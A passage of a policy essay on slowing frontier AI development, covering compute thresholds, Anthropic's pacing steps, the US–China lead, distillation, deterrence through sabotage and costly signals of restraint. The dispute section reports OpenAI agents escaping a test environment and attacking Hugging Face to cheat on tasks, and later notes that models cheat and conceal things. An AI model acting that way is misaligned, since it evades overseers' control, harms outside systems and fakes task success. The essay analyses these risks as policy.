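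A fixed reporting threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models each year, mainly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Estimates collected by Barnett put the yearly improvement anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the low end of that range, or in about seven months at the high end. Eventually, the cluster needed to train a dangerous model may be too small to notice.

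Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this would probably affect the company more than most competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently. Sacks objects that a lower threshold would burden smaller developers and so favour rich laboratories. It would also bring more ordinary models into any report, making it harder for a rival to find the important ones.

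The disclosure had a drawback, which McCandlish acknowledged. AI companies usually keep these numbers secret from competitors. Everyone, including Chinese developers short of advanced chips, could now see that record-setting models need less computing than most outsiders had assumed. A Chinese technology site reported McCandlish's remarks within a day. Knowing that something is possible can persuade a laboratory or a government to keep trying, even though it does not reveal how to do it. Another participant in the same online discussion concluded that secret AI projects would be easier to run than designers of international agreements had thought.

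### Other things to count

One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures going back several years. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Competitors rarely match a voluntary disclosure this quickly. However, both companies are American, and each disclosed a single measure that it chose itself. A defence ministry would find it much harder to do the same.

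Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards good results. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A country that reported only loss could therefore make large advances without its reported figures changing. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so their figures are not directly comparable.

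Another possibility is to count all the computing a company uses and report what it is for. A single training run may be modest while the research behind it is enormous. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

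progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour stays the same, doubling the computing available for research multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.45, an increase of about 37 per cent. The exponents are rough estimates, but on this view a rival would learn more from the size of a laboratory's research budget than from the size of its latest training run.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing to make models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to give outside evaluators access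 to its internal data.

A foreign government could use these percentages to judge how hard a company is pushing its research, but not how much of the work is military, because the customers in the 19 per cent might include the Pentagon. It would also have to trust an auditor working in the rival's country. It might accept one whom both governments had chosen, but neither could appoint such an auditor alone.

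## Whether the United States should slow frontier AI alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. They thought that the world might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

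Slowing down alone carries different risks for a company than for a government. If Anthropic slows down, it loses ground first to OpenAI and Google, and it cannot make them follow. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, summarising an earlier report on a possible pause, gave the usual objection that a laboratory that stops while its competitors advance falls behind without making anyone safer. If the US government slows all its companies by law, none of them gains on another, and the main remaining worry is China. By early December 2026, one American company had chosen to delay a model, but the government had not adopted a slowdown as policy.

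### The dispute from September to December 2026

On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

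He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the United States would then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that development should slow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

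Officials in Washington were much less receptive. On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the laboratories accountable for what they built, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

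Some Chinese commentators thought the two American camps wanted the same thing. Qi (2026) interviewed several of them for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought that American officials wanted to preserve their country's dominance and that American companies were nervous about how fast Chinese models were improving. He predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, had already responded to the calls for a slowdown by criticising "fear-mongering".

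Experts quoted in a state newspaper are likely to stay close to the official line, but their suspicion had some basis. Amodei had also urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that his proposals would hold China back whether or not the Americans slowed down. Osgood advised presenting a conciliatory step as part of a policy of reducing tension, which is difficult to do while calling for more pressure in the same essay.

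Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month for a three-day summit. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that a regular dialogue on the subject was due to meet by November. The channel is a confidence-building measure like the 1963 hotline. It could help if a runaway AI system in one country attacked computers in the other and the attack looked like a government operation. But neither leader agreed to any limits, so the summit did not change what either country would gain by racing.

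On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety work. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

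In the essay announcing these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He wanted Congress to require safety assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days instead of Anthropic's 14. He also praised the White House for the new channel with China.

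A week later, on 6 December, he went further and backed a pause, provided it was verifiable and included China. According to AsiaOne, his more realistic hope was that democracies would slow down while using export and security measures to constrain China. He also hoped that China would limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party's control.

China's foreign ministry replied on 8 December through its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, who called for prompt measures to keep AI "from getting out of control" and for a global framework based on broad consensus, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). This was milder than the ministry's September reply but contained no offer to slow down. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) had suggested that China's position might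 change as its companies found signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. One milder reply at a press briefing is very weak evidence that this change has begun.

### How much time Anthropic's steps bought

Amodei described six weeks as a "very substantial" delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

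That estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas and improving their methods while the large training run waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but three days is less than a sixtieth of a six-month lead.

The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran similar calculations for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

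| Step | Milestone postponed | Median or modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
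| 60–90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A wait can delay a distant milestone by longer than the wait itself because it slows each generation of models, and each generation helps build the next. But the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the numbers are highly uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

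Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock point out that his 14-day waiting period would gain far less time than that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher, comparing AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85.

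The six-week delay could still be useful if Anthropic uses the time well. Amodei wanted to make the next model safer and to protect its weights from theft, and better protection would also help preserve the American lead. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if they were free to publish what they saw.

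### How long the American lead is

A government that wants to slow down without falling behind needs to know how far ahead it is. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is well placed to know, but he used the figure to show that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, and a shorter lead makes that delay look larger.

An independent estimate from the start of 2026 is similar. Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many tests and found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

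Qi prefers a different measure, the 2.7 per cent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models reported in the Stanford AI Index of 2026. A small percentage gap does not necessarily mean a short lead, because it cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. Two models with similar scores on a test of general ability can also differ greatly in how well they carry out long research projects, and that ability matters more if AI is about to speed up AI research.

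All these figures compare publicly available models. American and Chinese companies may have better models that they have not released. To decide how much of its lead to give up, the US government would also need intelligence about Chinese laboratories, and it would be wise to leave a margin for error.

If AI progress doubles in speed in both countries, a six-month lead covers an advance that used to take a year. The lead then protects better against a rival, but each month of restraint gives up more progress.

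### Reasons to slow down first

An accident with American AI would probably hurt Americans first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and no decision by China could have prevented the attack. If American companies are close to building systems they cannot control, slowing them down reduces that danger even if China continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced technology creates risk, so restraint by the leader makes everyone safer until the follower catches up. The argument for slowing alone is weaker if less advanced systems are also dangerous, because China's programme then adds to the risk even before it catches up.

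Researchers can also use extra time better than they once could. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could barely deceive anyone or act in the world. He compares studying their dangers then to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 sometimes cheat and conceal things, so researchers can study why and test remedies.

A lead gives a country time to do this work. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, China continues at full speed, and American companies slow to half speed. China catches up after 12 months. By then the American companies have made six months of progress in a year, so they have gained six extra months. If they stop completely instead, China catches up after six months, and they have again gained six months. However quickly a country uses up its lead, it cannot gain more time than the length of that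 lead unless its rival slows down too.

That limit is a serious problem for anyone who thinks making AI safe will take much longer. Using all of a 12-month lead would provide only the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

### Whether China would slow down too

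Slowing American AI development would also slow Chinese laboratories if they depend on American progress. One way they can depend on it is through distillation, in which a laboratory sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model stops improving, the laboratory eventually runs out of better answers to copy.

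Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model, one of the laboratories redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

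These reports show that Chinese developers want the newest American outputs, but not how much more slowly they would progress without them. Sources for the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) disagreed about this. An unnamed American official said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official had a reason to blame copying, because it is easier to admit than a failure of export controls, and people close to the developers had a reason to play it down.

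A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Let L be the American lead in months and d the share of Chinese progress that would slow in step with American progress. If the United States moves at a fraction s of full speed, China moves at d × s + (1 − d). The gap then closes at a rate of (1 − d)(1 − s), and the total delay the United States can buy before China catches up is

L / (1 − d).

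| American lead | Delay if China does not slow (d = 0) | Delay if d = 25% | Delay if d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

The values of d are invented, because nobody has published a measured one. Distillation helps teach a model how to answer and carry out tasks, but a laboratory still needs its own chips, data and base model. If copying became less useful, the laboratory could also do more original research, which would lower d over time. On the other hand, Chinese laboratories also learn from American papers and products. A moderate value seems more plausible than either extreme. A slowdown would then still put the United States at a disadvantage, though a somewhat smaller one than it first appears.

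The United States could also deprive Chinese laboratories of new outputs to copy, without slowing its own research, by keeping its best models private or blocking suspicious accounts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that American companies have already made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result, though he gives no data. If he is right, the American lead is growing, but American restraint would also slow China less, because China would be relying more on its own work. Amodei wants both to slow down and to prevent distillation. Preventing distillation makes L larger and d smaller, so it could either lengthen or shorten the delay that slowing down can achieve.

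### Reasons to wait for China

Johnson objects that a slowdown would give up the United States' lead. This is the most important objection if advanced AI confers lasting power, because a country that let its rival overtake it might never regain the lead. A slowdown could also be dangerous before China took the lead, because a hostile rival close behind may gamble on unsafe technology, as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

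The country that slowed down would also bear the economic cost. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, AI investment could account for up to 2.5 per cent of American output in 2027, and AI shares fell after the September statements. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and OpenAI was preparing to do so. Investors who expect rapid growth will put pressure on any company that slows down alone. This is one reason a law would be easier to sustain than a promise.

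The worry about lost bargaining power applies here too, but a slowdown differs from destroying weapons because a government can end it within days. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

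The threat to resume would give Washington some leverage if China believed it. China might doubt it if a long pause had scattered research teams or created a large public majority for continuing it. China could also agree to talks simply to prolong them while it caught up. Lifland's plan therefore needs a deadline, or a level of Chinese progress that would trigger a restart.

China would have no obligation to follow, and it could distrust the offer for the same reason Reagan distrusted Gorbachev's test halt in 1985. Reagan complained that the Soviets had finished their tests, and Ma makes a very similar complaint that a leader wants others to slow once its lead becomes hard to keep.

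### Two arguments against racing

Some writers reject the idea that winning the race to build advanced AI makes a country safer. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, responds to this kind of thinking. It starts from the assumptions that could justify a race: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and governments know this and act rationally. It then argues that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous in three ways.

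Racing to build frontier AI is attractive only if the prize is enormous, but a prize that large also makes attacks, rushed work on control, and unchecked power likely. A rival that expects permanent defeat has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leading programme before it succeeds. The leader, fearing such an attack or a last-minute loss, has less time to make sure it can control what it builds. If the project succeeds, whoever directs the new system may hold so much power that courts and elections can no longer restrain them, so a country that wins the race could lose its democracy.

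Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, because each races only when it doubts the other will hold back. The same is true in RAND's game when the shared harm from racing is high. This supports efforts to verify what the other side is doing, but it does not support the United States stopping alone if it expects China to race.

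Amodei would weigh the risks differently. He accepts that losing control of AI is a danger, but thinks careful companies can make it very small. He regards a world in which an authoritarian state builds advanced AI first as unacceptable. Someone with his views would have to weigh the threat to democracy from an American project against the threat from a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also depends on Beijing sharing their assumptions. A government that really believes warnings of catastrophe are fear-mongering would see less reason either to launch a preventive attack or to accept limits.

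This argument is weaker if superintelligence brings wealth and better weapons but no lasting dominance. A rival would then have little reason to risk a nuclear war over it, though two countries rushing to build it could still create something they cannot control.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safety rules that might slow its AI companies. He disputes three promises behind this belief. The first is a durable lead, which he doubts because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. The second is faster innovation, but he argues that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and attract investment. The third is better security, which he thinks deregulation undermines, first by giving adversaries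 tools for information warfare, then by making biological weapons easier to build, and eventually by putting uncontrollable systems into use.

His first point has held up fairly well, since the Stanford figure for 2026 was still below 3 per cent. But if leads disappear within months, the United States could not slow down for long without losing its lead. Someone like Johnson could accept Abiri's evidence and conclude that the United States must not lose any time. Abiri would answer that a temporary lead is not worth a permanent loss of safety. That is persuasive only if the lead would not have decided anything important while it lasted.

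Rules for testing and security may cost companies little, and may even help them sell to cautious customers. But a rule designed to slow research necessarily makes them lose research time, however clear it is. Abiri therefore supports the first three of Amodei's proposed laws well, on risk assessment, testing and evaluators, but offers much less support for a limit on the speed of research.

### Between a pause and a race

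One middle course is for the United States to slow down only as far as its lead allows. Amodei takes roughly this position in response to fears about China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him as claiming that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for restraining China. He agrees with Amodei on both points, but criticises Anthropic for trying to stay in front to set an example, since this encourages others to race too. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, also accepts that domestic rules might have to come before an international deal.

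The estimates suggest that the United States could impose a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and keep its lead, though with little margin. The wait would set the United States back roughly two to five months, depending on the milestone. With a seven-month lead, it would still be ahead when AI could do most office work, but with a four-month lead, China could catch up before then. A law could reduce this risk by letting officials shorten the wait when Chinese models came within a set distance of American ones. Chinese companies would then also know that catching up would make the Americans speed up.

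A conditional offer like Amodei's December proposal would not put the American lead at risk, but it is weak evidence of restraint. The offer would be more convincing if Washington said exactly what it would stop and how Chinese inspectors could check. Leicht and Singer warn that the science of verification is still young, so nobody yet knows how much a government could promise to show.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the United States should combine any offer to China with pressure. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle it, most obviously by restricting its supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The threat is meant to make refusing a deal worse for China. Suppose, with invented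 numbers, that racing freely is worth 4 to China and a deal that preserves the American lead is worth 3, so China refuses the deal. China would accept the same deal if losing access to chips reduced the value of racing to 2.

For this to work, China has to believe that agreeing would end the pressure. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", but controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to agree. The administration could offer to relax some of them in return for a verified slowdown, although the extra chips would help China catch up if it cheated. The administration could also promise China a larger share of the benefits, which makes mutual caution easier to sustain in RAND's game.

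China can apply pressure too. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. ABC News reports that the two governments were still working to restore supplies at the September summit. A threat to hold back Chinese AI could provoke a similar response and confirm the belief that talk of safety is a cover for containment. The threat would also fit poorly with a pause meant to show good faith, so a government would probably have to choose which to try first.

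Congress could run a less risky experiment by imposing a 60-day waiting period for one year and renewing it only if China adopted a similar rule. Unlike Amodei's offer, this would require American companies to give something up immediately, but the loss would be limited if China did nothing. Judging whether China had complied would be hard, because the rule concerns which model a company's engineers use internally. American evaluators embedded at Anthropic can see that, but nobody has proposed a way to get evaluators whom Washington would trust into DeepSeek or Alibaba.

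## Promising not to use an AI lead against rivals' survival

A waiting period like the one Amodei wants would slow American companies but leave them ahead of China's. Chinese leaders would still have to consider what Washington might do with that lead once AI could decide a war. If they expected the United States to use it to destroy them, they might attack while they still could. To lower that risk, the American government could promise never to use advanced AI against another country's survival, and try to give China reasons to believe the promise. The United States could still develop AI at any speed, because the promise would limit only how it uses the technology.

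### Why a rival might attack first

According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. The outcome depends on the size of the gap between the two countries, so reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically give the United States control.

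The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could give any country such control over a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or give it a perfect defence against them. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from networks.

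Fearon may well be right, but a mistaken fear can also start a war. Karl Mueller of RAND, who wrote another chapter, thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what it can really do. Some evidence comes from *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Chinese officials with the same belief might reason the same way, though an exercise is a weak guide to what a government would risk.

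An attacker could fire missiles at data centres or power stations, corrupt a training run, bribe or kill researchers, or sabotage a chip factory. Mueller notes that states have used or considered nearly all these methods against countries developing nuclear weapons.

He also warns against assuming that China would want to attack. Its leaders might avoid sabotage because they would rather let the Americans do the pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use.

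### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

One way to prevent a dangerous lead is to threaten anyone who tries to gain it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. The sabotage could start with secretly disrupting training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, however, a state would strike before its rival finished building the AI rather than retaliate after an attack.

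Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the clearest example of what should provoke sabotage: a large fleet of AI systems designing its own successors without human researchers. They think states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so governments should discuss in advance what would provoke them and how they would escalate. They also want rivals to see more of each other's programmes, and think a state should avoid protecting its data centres so heavily that it seems to be preparing a bid for dominance.

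The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr and two colleagues had already criticised the plan, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, on fragile chip supply chains and on laboratories with lax security. Both sides could be right, since an attack that delays one training run may do little to stop a national programme.

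Mazarr also doubts that spies could learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and he sees no obvious moment to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar criticism. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that every AI race has this problem, and that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right that poor information is dangerous in any race. But Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and a policy of sabotage does make a false alarm more likely to end in an attack.

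Their strongest objection is that a state threatened with sabotage may have little reason to stop its programme. It loses the programme if it stops and may lose it to sabotage if it continues. If the two losses are equal, it might as well continue and hope to finish before anyone attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest threatening only the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research. A state could then give up those methods and keep the rest of its programme, which makes the threat much more persuasive. But its rival would still need to know which methods it was using.

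Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that this kind of claim ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

### Why a rival might not believe the promise

Power gained later can far outweigh any penalty that a government accepts now. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A trillion-dollar fine sounds enormous today, but it might mean little to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how a future government would behave once it no longer needed to fear anyone.

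Intentions can also change, either because a new president takes office or because the current one becomes more ambitious as dominance becomes achievable. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, because in models of signalling each state usually has a fixed "type", such as restrained or aggressive.

They use a short formula to show how it can cause a war. Let c be the cost to China of a preventive war, V what it would lose if the United States used its power to destroy it, and p the chance that a restrained American government turns aggressive. China waits only if

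p ≤ c / V.

If, to use invented numbers, c is 20 and V is 100, China attacks once it puts the chance above 20 per cent.

The formula assumes that the United States is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese leaders might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, and that an American government would use it to destroy them. If they put the chances at 50, 50 and 60 per cent, each given that the earlier conditions hold, the overall danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15 per cent, so they wait. If new American models raise the first two chances to 90 per cent each, the danger rises to about 49 per cent. Washington would then have to bring the last chance below about 25 per cent to prevent an attack.

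The United States therefore has to reassure rivals much more as evidence of its power grows. But Patell and Guest point out that a rival might expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to hold until then.

### What four kinds of costly signal can achieve

CSET's four kinds of costly signal differ in when the state takes a loss and whether its later behaviour changes the size of that loss. Patell and Guest model each one. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 50 by using its AI lead to destroy China as a power, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The United States and China would each lose 20 in a preventive war, and continued peace is worth 0. The table gives the results for the aggressive government after it has gained its lead.

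| Signal | Payoff if it breaks the promise | Payoff if it keeps the promise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, penalty of 30 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 0 | Break it |
| Tying hands, penalty of 60 | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 | Keep it |
| Sunk or installment cost of 60 | 50 − 60 = −10 | −60 | Break it |
| Reducible cost, deposit of 60 | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 | Keep it |

A government ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its word. A president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a breach. The penalty works only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, here 50. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive government can make the promise, wait until it has its lead and then break it for a net gain of 20.

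With a penalty of 60, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it. China cannot tell from the promise which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to know. It could tell in one special case, where the penalty is at least 70 and an aggressive government expects to lose at least 20 if it leaves its lead unused and China catches up. That government would rather fight now than make the promise.

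Public anger is unlikely to deter a leader from breaking the promise. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they thought the country had gained from it. Other states usually punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter less to a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think there would still be some penalty, since the United States might value its reputation and could prosper from AI without dominating anyone.

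A sunk cost is one that a state bears immediately and cannot recover. Governments often use sunk costs to show that they are willing to fight, for example by mobilising troops. Sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint, because an aggressive government gains more from being left alone than a restrained one does. In the example, a restrained government would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid a preventive war. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one.

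Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fall due later but still do not depend on whether the state keeps its promise. An aggressive government can therefore imitate this signal too.

A reducible cost is like a deposit that the state pays in advance and recovers if it behaves as promised. A deposit of 60 deters an aggressive government as much as a penalty of 60, and it does not depend on voters or foreign governments getting angry. In Patell and Guest's model, though, the state also loses its deposit if the rival attacks anyway, which gives it a reason to hesitate before paying.

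Even these better signals can fail because of the power shift problem. If AI makes dominance worth 500 instead of 50, a government can forfeit the 60 and still gain 440. The type shift problem then also matters, because a later government that wants dominance more could break a promise its predecessor would have kept.

### Measures a government could take now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, starting with diplomacy. A private assurance proves little because it is easy to give, but officials who repeat the same commitment for years give a rival some evidence that American aims are stable. Regular talks also let American officials find out whether China believes their promises, which they might otherwise learn too late. The talks can also draw attention to uses of AI that would benefit both countries, such as eliminating diseases.

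A second measure is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want an AI system to behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, both in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers could train models to refuse to help violate such promises. The government could regulate who may use a version without this limit, require an audit whenever someone removes the limit, and publish changes to the specification.

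This would signal American intentions but would not be a guarantee. Training does not always produce the intended behaviour, and anyone with a model's weights can easily undo it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it impossible for the United States to destroy a rival. To achieve one through AI models, the United States would have to prove that its known models were safe and that it had no hidden ones. It would also need to stop a safe model from helping to design an unsafe successor or inventing a weapon that worked without AI. Nobody yet knows how to do all this.

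Other measures concern the most secret American weapons, which the Pentagon develops in "special access programs". For some of these, the defence secretary need tell only a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exception for weapons developed with AI and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. The Pentagon official in charge of policy, who helps oversee these programmes, could also take part in talks with rivals.

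Congress could make a surprise attack harder to launch. Presidents have ordered strikes without its approval, including those on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. Several bills to strengthen Congress's role have failed, and their wording might not cover an attack using AI. For example, a 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by machines could end within an hour and involve no soldiers.

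Covert actions leave an even larger gap. The law normally requires the president to inform the congressional intelligence committees before one begins, but exceptions let the president delay notice or limit it to eight senior members of Congress. Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest fixed deadlines and notice to more committees.

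A foreign government could read the new laws but would not see the secret reports they produced, so it would have to trust Congress to object. Chinese leaders have little reason to expect Congress to do so in a crisis. Still, a law that forces a president to consult opponents is harder to reverse than a statement of policy, and it would do most to ease the fear that one future leader might act alone.

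### What a signal can give away

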